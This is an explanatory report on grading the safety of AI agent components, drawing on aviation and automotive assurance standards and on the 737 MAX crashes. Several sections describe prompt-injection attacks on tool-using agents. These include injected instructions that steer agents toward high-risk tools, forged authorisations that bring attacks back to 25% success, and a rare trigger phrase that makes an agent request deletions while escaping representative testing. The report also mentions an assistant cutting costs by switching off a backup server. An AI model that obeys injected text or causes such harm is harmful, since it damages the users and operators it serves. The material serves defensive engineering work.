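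Code outside the agent would check each tool call before the call runs. Depending on the rule, it would block a flow, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user. The code needs to know what each tool does, so Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Every tool would have to declare its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and whether its output is trustworthy.

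Labels also save a lot of review work. A library of 100 tools has 9,900 ordered pairs and 970,200 ordered triples, too many to review by hand. If the labels are correct, a single rule covers all of them by forbidding private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and harmless sequences such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying its participants remained possible. The test covered only the logic of the rules, and an engine to enforce them in a running agent was still future work. Rules can also conflict. One cautious policy they suggest forbids email after the agent has listed events, but the agent normally has to list events to find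 a clash and then send email about the change.

Graders should assign the level to the data flow and then to every part that must control it. The log reader would need only QM by itself. But if it labels a private log as public, the gateway will let the data out, so the reader's labels need level C, as do the labelling code and the gateway.

### Hiding high-risk tools

A designer can also reduce what an agent can do at any given moment. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats each tool visible to the model as temporary authority. An agent that only summarises an email does not need to see the tools for sending or deleting one. The paper's method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), hides such tools until the task requires them and someone has authorised their use.

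Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. Read-only tools are low risk, and tools that make reversible changes are medium risk. Tools are high risk if their actions are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or transfer something of value. If it is unclear which of two levels fits a tool, the higher one applies.

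Before each step, conventional code searches for the best chain of tools from the present facts to the goal. It minimises the number of steps plus *λ* times the total risk, where low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. If a high-risk tool would finish a task in one step and a chain of low-risk tools needs six, the scores are 1 + 4*λ* and 6, so the code chooses the low-risk chain once *λ* exceeds 1.25. The code then shows the model only the next tools in the chain, leaving out any medium-risk or high-risk tool that still lacks authorisation. If no tools remain, it offers a step that could obtain the authorisation, such as asking the user to confirm a recipient. If no such step exists, it stops and asks for help.

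Iyer and Babu built a benchmark with 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. It has 182 tasks, of which 80 make a high-risk tool tempting before anyone has authorised it. For each of these 80, they wrote three versions of an injected instruction, which gave 240 attack trials. They first used a scripted agent that obeys every injection if it can see the necessary tool:

| Tools shown to the agent | Medium-risk and high-risk tools visible per step | Successful attacks |
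|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next in the shortest chain, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| RACG, with *λ* = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

All five methods completed every ordinary task. With *λ* = 0.5, RACG still stopped every attack but completed only 89% of tasks, because it repeatedly selected short, dangerous chains and then withheld the tool they needed.

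Iyer and Babu then repeated the last two conditions with seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. For every model, 25% of attacks succeeded without the risk rules and none succeeded with RACG. These identical results show little about the models, because the dangerous tool was visible in exactly 20 of the 80 stress tasks and, where the interface allowed it, the test forced the model to choose a tool from a very short list. The experiment does confirm that a model cannot call a tool that the platform withholds.

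The guarantee holds only if the platform rejects calls to hidden tools, even when the model guesses their names, and untrusted text can never set an authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge authorisations, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. The choice of authorisation also matters. In their benchmark, reading a file establishes the approval needed to delete it. A company that copied this rule carelessly could treat a ticket as authorised because the agent had read it, although Iyer and Babu require such approvals to come from verified metadata or the user's explicit action.

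RACG also does not prevent misuse after authorisation, and Iyer and Babu acknowledge that risk labels for single tools miss dangerous sequences. Suppose the support agent has confirmed that an email will go to the customer who opened the ticket. RACG would then reveal the email tool, and the agent could use it to send that customer another customer's log lines. The flow rules of Doshi and colleagues could stop this, as could CaMeL or FIDES, so RACG and flow control work best together.

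### Other published schemes

Companies and governments have published several schemes for grading agents and their actions. Most determine how much freedom an agent gets, but these schemes rarely specify how much evidence a component needs.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, grades the tickets in its internal IT service by severity, reversibility and whether human review is feasible. The agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. In the middle tier, about 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the remedy. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos puts password resets in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. That grade would be a mistake for the support agent, because whoever resets a customer's password could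 log in as the customer and confirm a deletion.

The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, grades whole agents on five levels of agency and reviews agents at higher levels more thoroughly. OSSASAI's *Assurance Levels*, a community specification, has three levels based on the type of deployment, from a single local user to a system serving many organisations and holding regulated data. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* summarises an industry standard with 49 controls in six risk areas. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggests measures of exposure that could make ratings less subjective, such as the maximum value of the transactions an agent may initiate and the time needed to detect, contain and reverse an error.

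| Scheme | What it grades | What the grade decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dayos, in IMDA | Types of ticket | Whether the agent acts alone, with approval or not at all |
| MSD, in IMDA | Whole agents | How thoroughly the company reviews them |
| OSSASAI | Deployments | Which security requirements apply |
| Iyer and Babu | Single tools | When the model can see them |
| Doshi and colleagues | Data flows and tool sequences | Whether code blocks, requires, allows or queries them |

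Lu and Bengio come closest to grading the parts of an agent system, though they assign no levels. In their architecture, a scaffold proposes actions, and a "harness" controls the agent's information, tools, permissions and network connections. Before a consequential action, supervisory models, conventional checks and independent verifiers supply evidence, and the harness can permit the action, restrict it, send it to a person or fall back to something safer. The boundary of what needs assurance depends on the system being considered, so an agent with all its safeguards can be one component of a larger system. A hospital that bought the support agent could therefore assign the whole product a level based on its role there.

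They also propose a silent monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel. The monitor cannot disturb the agent or the guard, so it can have a low assurance level without endangering components with higher levels. But it cannot block actions, so a wrong deletion would be complete before anyone read the monitor's report.

Government guidance is more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call the relevant standards immature and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. NIST's draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and could help engineers list hazards.

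Under the Australian advice, the support agent should not have the deletion tool, and the worked assignment suggests the same. The customer already has to log in and confirm the deletion on the account page, so that page could also delete the database. The agent would only need to send the customer a link.

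## The view that learned components can earn levels of their own

The worked assignment could leave the model at QM because conventional code can check the most important facts, such as who owns a database. Those who would grade learned components argue that for some functions, no conventional program can do the job or check the result. For example, a program cannot look up whether an aircraft on a foggy runway has drifted two metres to the left, or whether a customer will misunderstand an email. For such functions, engineers must either give up the function or gather evidence about the learned component itself.

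In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path as examples of problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. They work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, so they have a commercial interest in getting such functions approved.

Guards reduce the difficulty but don't remove it. A guard that catches wrong runway positions needs its own way of finding the runway. If that method were as good as the camera and the network, engineers wouldn't need the network. If it is poorer, as Fenn and colleagues expect, the guard will miss some errors. Aviation's requirement of level C even in a guarded function also suggests that some difficulty remains.

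### The draft aviation standard

The evidence normally used to assure software doesn't transfer well to neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing. DO-178C also expects source code to be traceable to requirements, but a reviewer can't trace an individual weight to a requirement.

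SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill this gap. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft of the committee's standard, which carries both numbers. The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run, assured as a single entity. System engineers give the constituent its requirements and its level in the usual way. Existing standards still govern the software and hardware that run the model, and the new standard covers the work between system engineering and that implementation.

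A smaller relative of the support agent shows what that work involves. Suppose the hosting company trains a classifier to sort tickets into deletions, restarts and everything else. If it followed the aviation approach, it would:

1. Define the task, the error rate it can tolerate and the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the classifier must work (for example, English tickets of up to 500 words).
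2. Collect tickets that cover this domain, check their labels, and divide them into separate sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. Train the model and record the data, settings and software, so that an auditor can trace how this version came about.
4. Measure its performance on the test set, along with its stability under small changes and its behaviour in adverse conditions.
5. Convert the model to run on the live server and confirm that the conversion has not degraded it.

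The amount of evidence depends on the level, as it does in DO-178C. EASA's 2024 concept paper takes a similar approach, marking each objective at each level as required with independence, required, or left to the applicant's discretion. One of its harder objectives is to provide a quantifiable generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data its developers used.

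A learned component can earn a level this way and still give some wrong answers. In conventional software, a wrong answer means there is a fault to find and correct, but SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performing at set thresholds within an accepted amount of error. A vision model that misses one runway marking in 10,000 may therefore be fully compliant, and the rest of the aircraft has to tolerate the misses.

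### Limits and publication

As of August 2025, the draft covered only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and only models that do not change after deployment. It went no higher than level C, so developers could not use it at all if the hazard assessment required level A or B. It also excluded information security and human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported the same year that the committee had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

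Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. A first ballot at SAE International drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The ceiling of level C comes from the 2025 drafts, so the final text could change it. The standard will not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until a second issue.

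Learned components can be useful even if they are limited to level C. Under the aviation rules for functional failure sets, a learned component at level C could in principle work beside an independent conventional one at level A, even if their combined failure would be catastrophic. Engineers cannot lower levels this way inside the constituent, because EASA's concept paper forbids it for any item there.

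EASA was also stricter than the draft about ground systems, such as those for air traffic control, which have their own scales. On one of these scales, the draft allows software up to level 2, but EASA said it would at first refuse anything above level 3. EASA could therefore reject a product that fully complies with the standard.

### What regulators and car makers cover

Europe is writing general rules first. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*), and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal is due to apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

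The November proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems. EASA's concept paper classes language models as hybrid, as does *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia. The rules proposed so far therefore do not cover language models. The draft third issue of the concept paper, from June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, but EASA's announcement does not mention language models.

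The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. In one, Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to replace a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the network had to meet the same requirements even though it was a small part of a larger program. This is a useful precedent, but it doesn't support the claim that learned components are indispensable, because a conventional algorithm already existed. The developers could also compare the network with that algorithm, an option that developers of a runway vision system would lack.

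According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the deployed model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The difference would matter to a company that buys access to a language model, because it can test the model but cannot produce records of training data it has never seen.

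ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. A PAS is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles. It works alongside ISO 26262 and adds guidance on errors that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a detector failing to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods.

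| Document | Position in late 2026 | What it covers | Language models and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Supervised models that do not change in service, up to level C in the 2025 drafts | Outside |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Supervised and unsupervised learning that assists or works with people | Outside until EASA adds hybrid and generative AI |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Not named in the announcement |
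| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Mainly machine learning in production road vehicles | A model built into a car could fall within it, but the support agent could not |

Widening the scope of these documents would not be enough to cover agents. EASA's objectives for a bought-in model require the applicant to analyse the functions it will not use and prepare to deactivate them. The ticket classifier has only three outputs, but the language model in the support agent can write exploits, imitate a manager's style and translate Latin. Nobody can list all its other abilities, let alone deactivate them.

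The rule against models that change in service is also hard to apply to an agent with memory. The support agent's weights may stay fixed, but a note saved to its memory on Monday can change what it does on Friday. To follow the rule, an engineer would have to treat the memory as part of the constituent and either freeze it or restrict what it may contain.

### A level A argument for a small network

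Some researchers have tried to go beyond level C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown, for example when the pilot is incapacitated. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and a conventional flight management system combines the three estimates and steers. The FAA sponsored the work, but it is not FAA policy.

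Paul and colleagues use three "overarching properties" instead of DO-178C's list of objectives. Intent means the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, correctness means the product behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and innocuity means any part of the product that the specification does not require does no unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. A short argument for each property connects the network's training data and test results to the hazards of the whole aircraft.

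The hazard analysis identifies two ways the network could fail. It could give a wrong position because noise or a tilt has distorted the image, or it could receive a kind of image that its training did not cover. A filter in front of each network removes unfamiliar images, so the network gives no position instead of a wrong one. That would be an improvement for a motor that is safe when stopped, but here losing steering and steering incorrectly are both catastrophic, so the filter helps only if another camera still has a usable view. If fog makes all three images unfamiliar, the aircraft has no guidance.

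The network itself is tiny. It reduces each image to 8 by 16 pixels and has four layers with 160 neurons in total, because its original designers wanted to analyse it with a formal verification tool. They trained versions of it on simulated images from a single runway. The following error scores combine the squared errors in position and heading, so lower is better:

| Training images | Error in the morning | Error at night |
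|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 21.6 |
| Morning, afternoon, overcast and night | 3.2 | 15.7 |

The version trained on morning images was about 45 times worse at night. Testing it on another 100,000 morning images would have made its developers more certain of its morning performance without showing them how it performed at night. Training on all four conditions helped considerably, but someone first had to think of including night images. Time of day is an obvious variable for a runway camera, but no comparable list of conditions exists for everything that customers may write in a ticket.

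### Contracts between an agent's layers

One attempt to extend component evidence to agents uses probabilistic contracts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, the 2026 paper on the missing theory for combining safety mechanisms, proposes them between three layers of an agent. An assume-guarantee contract guarantees a result if the component's inputs meet a stated condition. A probabilistic one guarantees it with at least a stated probability, which suits a learned component because it allows for some errors.

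Suppose the support agent had separate contracts for three layers, which read tickets, choose actions and carry them out. The first layer extracts the customer's request correctly at least 99.9% of the time. Given a correct request, the second chooses a permissible action at least 99% of the time. Given a permissible action, the third carries it out correctly at least 99.99% of the time. The probability that all three succeed is then at least 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 98.9%. Adding the permitted failure rates (0.1% + 1% + 0.01%) gives nearly the same result, a total failure rate of at most 1.11%.

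This calculation does not require the layers to be independent, because each figure takes the success of the earlier layers as given. This is an advantage over the arithmetic for redundant barriers. But the weakest layer dominates the total, so making the third layer ten times better would barely change it. Failures also accumulate over the agent's loop. If a ticket takes 20 steps and every step has the same bound, the guarantee for the whole ticket falls to about 80%.

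Each contract also depends on its stated condition being true in use, and each number needs evidence to support it. If engineers estimate the three rates from separate samples at 95% confidence each, they can have only 85% confidence in all three together unless they know more about how the estimates are related. The contracts organise the evidence well and show which figure is missing, which for an agent is nearly always the one for the language model.

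### How much testing can establish

The calculation behind the 300 planted deletions also applies to a component. Suppose it passes *n* independent trials without a failure, and the trials are drawn from the conditions it will meet in service. The highest failure rate *p* still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 5%, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free trials | Time at 10,000 tickets a month |
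|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 25,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the first figure.

Supporters of component evidence can fairly reply that software tests run in parallel. At one cent per trial, 3 billion trials would cost $30 million, which a large AI developer could afford. It is harder to find 3 billion realistic tickets. A language model could write them, but the trials would then sample the model's approximation of customer tickets. Real tickets are not fully independent either. If 3,000 of them follow 300 templates, and tickets from the same template nearly always succeed or fail together, the bound on the failure rate is closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

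Code or a person must also judge every result. Code can check whether the agent asked to delete the wrong database, but a person may need two minutes to decide whether an email is misleading. At that pace, 3,000 trials take 100 hours, and 300,000 take one person about five years of full-time work.

A better reply is that conventional software is not expected to pass 3 billion tests either, because its level rests on the rigour of its development. Learning assurance is supposed to give a trained model a similar basis. Guidance for learned components relies heavily on committee judgement, as DO-178C does, but DO-178C is also supported by decades of safe flying, while the guidance for learned components has little experience to support it yet. The Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) acknowledged that the justification for its own objectives for autonomous systems was stronger in theory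 than in practice.

### Adding prior confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers combine such process evidence with test results. Robin Bloomfield, who also co-wrote the case for guards, helped develop it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before testing begins. Few people could defend such a distribution. Engineers using the conservative version need only a much more limited statement, such as "we are 90% confident that this component has no fault that could cause this failure". They then use the prior distribution least favourable to the component among those that fit the statement.

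Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the failure rate is zero, and suppose that engineers want to claim a rate of at most *p*. The least favourable assumption puts the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*, where a bad component is hardest to detect. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

For 95% confidence in a failure rate of at most 10⁻³, this gives:

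| Prior confidence in a fault-free component | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,140 |
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 80% | 1,558 |
| 90% | 747 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the testing to a quarter of what the ordinary rule requires, while weak confidence increases it. Engineers who begin with 95% confidence, as in the last row, have assumed what they set out to show. A rate of 10⁻⁹ requires about a million times as many trials, so even with 90% prior confidence, engineers would need some 747 million.

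Engineers can sometimes justify high confidence in conventional code as simple as the deletion guard. For a language model, however, the statement in the table is false, because the model's developers already know that it makes mistakes, and a single relevant failure rules out a failure rate of zero.

They could make a weaker statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴. They would then need about 830 trials, which is still far fewer than without any prior confidence. But they must support the 90% with something other than those trials, or they count the same evidence twice. High benchmark scores are themselves test results, usually from tasks unlike the company's own. The quality of the training process would be legitimate support if models trained in a certain way were known to reliably achieve low failure rates in a certain role, but no one has shown this for agents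 that handle deletions. The developers of a narrow network like the cruising altitude adviser are in a better position because they can compare it with the older algorithm over its whole range of inputs.

### Attackers and updates

This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble future use, but an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't. Suppose a certain phrase makes the support agent's model request a deletion, and that it appears in one ordinary ticket in 10 million. A run of 3,000 representative trials has about a 0.03% chance of including it. The company could truthfully report a failure rate below 10⁻³ even though an attacker who found the phrase could succeed every time.

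The 2025 aviation draft left out this problem, and EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on information security. EASA addresses it in its concept paper, asking applicants to identify the security risks specific to machine learning, mitigate them and verify that the mitigations work. EASA also asks for monitors that detect when inputs fall outside the range and distribution for which developers have established the model's performance.

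Such monitors suit cameras and other sensors better than text. Sensor noise or a sticker on a runway sign may produce an image with unusual statistics, but a malicious ticket can consist of ordinary English. Formal verification also suits sensors better. A tool may be able to prove that no small change in the brightness of 128 pixels moves a network's position estimate by more than a metre. But a small change to a sentence, such as deleting "not", should change the answer, so a proof that small changes have no effect would be undesirable even if it were possible.

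Developers can attack the model themselves before release, and any successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If they find none after a month, they have learned something about their own skill and effort, but they cannot convert that into a failure rate against a cleverer attacker. Supporters of component evidence can best answer this problem by narrowing the component's role. The ticket classifier can also be fooled, but at worst it puts a ticket in the wrong one of three queues, so its level can rest on ordinary error rates while the deletion guard handles deliberate attacks.

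EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists model updates among the changes AI systems may be sensitive to. The standard response is to freeze the model. The FAA intends at first to approve only "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, and not "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. Under EASA's concept paper, changing the computer or software that runs the model also requires analyzing which evidence still holds.

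Freezing a network is practical for an aircraft maker that owns it, but the hosting company rents its model, and the supplier may retire the tested version within a year or two. A new version that scores higher on average may still fail on tickets that the old one handled correctly, so the company has to repeat the 3,000 trials. It could rely partly on the old version's results, but only with an argument that the update has not made this particular failure more likely, and usually only the supplier has the information needed to make that argument.

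Changes by the company also count. A new sentence in the standing instructions or a new tool description changes the model's input on every ticket. If the constituent includes the data processing that the model needs, as the aviation draft defines it, such an edit changes the graded component even though the model's weights stay the same. Companies edit these texts far more casually than an aircraft maker edits flight software. Any level the model earned would therefore require control over changes to its prompts and a set of trials short enough to repeat after every edit.

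## The view that general-purpose agents cannot be graded part by part

Engineers have to know what job an agent does, whether they rely on guards or on evidence about the model. The support agent has a fixed job, so they can start by identifying its hazards. Sceptics argue that nobody can complete even this first step for an agent without a fixed job, such as an office assistant with a browser, a command line and instructions to help with whatever comes up.

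### Hazard analysis without a defined task

The severity of a component's failure depends on what people are using the component for. The office assistant might tidy a spreadsheet on Monday and edit the payroll program on Tuesday, using the same model and the same command line. A wrong command would waste a few minutes in the first task but could leave a thousand people unpaid in the second. An engineer grading the command line the week before could not have known which severity to base the grade on, because the user had not yet thought of either task.

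Bloomfield and Rushby separate this difficulty from the problem of understanding learned components. A model's developer who understood the weights completely would still not know that a customer plans to connect the model to a payroll system. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave the hazard analysis and safety requirements to the developers of each application.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that integrity levels have two limits when applied to AI. First, engineers can't quantify the novel failures of large models as they do for control equipment, so it is hard to decide how much risk to tolerate. Second, the techniques that justify confidence in a level, such as static analysis and formal verification, don't transfer to learned models because they assume that a system's design determines its behaviour, whereas the design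 of a learning system determines only how it learns.

The problem of quantifying failures matters more for Khlaaf's own method than for aviation, where severity alone sets the software level. The method rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, but Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihood to future research.

She argues more broadly that evaluating the risks of a general model is intractable because the model has so many possible applications. She compares this with aircraft certification, in which regulators approve a particular design under specific requirements. They have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

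Khlaaf also objects to treating alignment, a model's conformity to human goals and values, as a substitute for safety. Hazard analysis has to include the harm a system could do while meeting its specification. For example, an assistant told to cut a company's computing bill could do so by switching off the backup server.

### Accidents without a failed part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents come from interactions between parts that each work as specified. This objection applies even to systems with a fixed job. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. According to the most likely explanation, its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, as their designers expected. The software followed its requirements by treating the signal as touchdown, and it shut off the engines too early. Developing either part more strictly to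 the same specification would not have saved the lander.

Leveson's method for finding such accidents is STPA, which Doshi and colleagues used to derive the rules for their calendar agent. It treats safety as a control problem. After listing losses and hazards, analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller gets. They then ask how each command in the diagram could be unsafe and why a controller might still issue it. The reason is often that the controller has a false picture of the process.

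Applied to the support agent's restart command, the questions might produce these answers:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when necessary | A server has frozen, and the agent keeps reading logs |
| The controller gives it when it causes harm | The server is halfway through moving a customer's data |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent restarts the web server before the database it depends on |
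| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent restarts half of a group of servers, which leaves two incompatible versions running |

No part has to break in any of these cases. Bloomfield and Rushby also report a claim that ordinary variations in many parts can coincide and produce a large failure, which engineers are unlikely to predict by studying the parts separately. They cite a school of thought that attributes runaway accidents to complex interactions and tight coupling, in which one event leads to the next with little slack. An agent's loop is tightly coupled because the result of each step enters the context of the next within seconds. Keeping deleted databases for 30 days loosens that coupling.

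### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes show how much safety depends on hazard analysis, even for a narrow function in a familiar environment. The main official accounts are *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, and *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, its American counterpart.

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up further when the wing already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which moves the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acts only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicates that the angle is too steep.

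In 2012, Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated without cause, and rated the hazard "major" in normal flight, two classes below catastrophic. At the time, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and kept the rating. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could now take it to its limit, instead of seven. Boeing's summary includes a low-speed simulator evaluation, which it rated "minor", but KNKT found that no simulated scenario had let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees.

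The rating depended on how pilots would respond. NTSB lists four assumptions, all consistent with FAA guidance. KNKT's account of two flights by the same Lion Air aircraft shows how they held up:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls | On the flight before the accident, the crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to find the remedy |
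| This takes no exceptional skill or strength | On the accident flight, the force on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75 |
| Pilots immediately retrim the aircraft to remove the force | Both crews pulled on the column within about three seconds but did not consistently retrim |
| Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised | The accident crew did not recognise a runaway stabiliser, which normally moves continuously, whereas MCAS paused after each correction |

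Boeing's simulator tests could not have revealed all of this, because they moved the stabiliser directly and left out the sensor fault. A falsely high reading also triggers a stall warning that shakes the captain's control column, along with alerts about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect the pilots' response. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each one fully.

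Boeing also had evidence against its assumptions. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and called the condition "catastrophic". According to CBS News, this result dates from 2012 and appeared in six internal reports, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers about it.

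Because the rating was only major, Boeing did not have to analyse which failures could trigger MCAS, and it could rely on a single sensor. KNKT estimated that such sensors fail about once in a million flight hours, although this figure is based on one failure in a young fleet. That rate is well within the limit for a major condition, 10⁻⁵ per hour, but ten times too high for a hazardous one. A catastrophic rating would normally have ruled out a single sensor whatever its failure rate.

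On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, the crew appear to have switched off the stabiliser's motor, which was the correct remedy, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Judging by the flight data, they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS acted again. All 157 people on board died.

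A correctly applied level is only as reliable as the hazard classification it is based on. The MCAS software did what Boeing had specified, so developing the same function to level A would only have made it respond more dependably to a false sensor reading. A higher hazard rating would have required the failure analysis and probably a second sensor. In Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once per event, and never more strongly than pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

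The worked assignment for the support agent contains a similar assumption about people. It rates a leaked key C2 because staff may revoke the key in time. But the malfunction that leaks the key might also restart servers repeatedly and flood the same staff with outage alarms. If that makes a timely response unlikely, the rating becomes C3, the sum rises from 9 to 10, and the gateway needs level D instead of C.

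Sceptics can reasonably ask how anyone will classify the hazards of an open-ended agent if Boeing, an experienced manufacturer, misjudged the hazard of one aircraft function. Defenders of assurance levels can answer that the investigators identified specific omissions, which other engineers can avoid. The crashes are therefore a better reason to test classifications than to abandon them. But testing Boeing's classification would have meant simulating a known sensor fault in known flight conditions, and there is no comparable list of faults and conditions for an open-ended agent.

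### Older doubts about integrity levels

Engineers criticised integrity levels for software long before anyone suggested them for AI. One complaint is that little evidence links a more demanding process to a particular failure rate, although IEC 61508 encourages people to assume such a link by using the same labels for both.

This assumption is very hard to test. If level A software caused one dangerous failure in a billion hours, researchers would need about ten billion hours of operation to expect ten failures. By KNKT's figures, the whole 737 fleet took 17 years to fly about 240 million hours. Aviation's good record supports its practice as a whole, including cautious designs and experienced staff, but does not show how much level A's extra objectives contribute. Khlaaf adds that rigorous techniques do not eliminate failures even in complex conventional software.

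Critics also object that levels differ between standards. The standards cover different harms, which is a bigger problem than the confusing use of opposite lettering in aviation and cars. The FAA's classes concern deaths, injuries and the safety of flight, so the loss of a customer's database would have no safety effect and would need only level E. Khlaaf's severity categories, which draw on a US military standard, put a significant loss of assets in the same top class as a death. Buyers therefore learn very little from a "level A" label on an agent component unless the vendor names the standard, the harm and the component's role.

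These criticisms weaken any claim that a level guarantees a failure rate. They apply less to using levels to decide where to focus effort, which requires only that more rigorous work tends to find more mistakes.

### Restricting the task

The most direct reply is to give the agent a defined task and a fixed set of tools. Khlaaf herself proposes a version of this, adapting the operational design domain from automated driving and adding categories such as the application, the people involved, the routes harm or attacks can take, and the assets at risk. Developers would consider the hazards in each category and assess every intended use separately. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for all conceivable tasks.

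For the support agent, this answers most of the objection about undefined functions. It doesn't help when one of the tools is general, such as a command line, which counts as a single tool but can do almost anything the computer can. Restricting the input is also harder for text than for driving. A car can often detect that it has left the motorway or that rain has started, but an agent may get no sign that an ordinary-looking ticket has taken it outside its domain. Leveson's objection also still applies, since even a few tools can combine harmfully.

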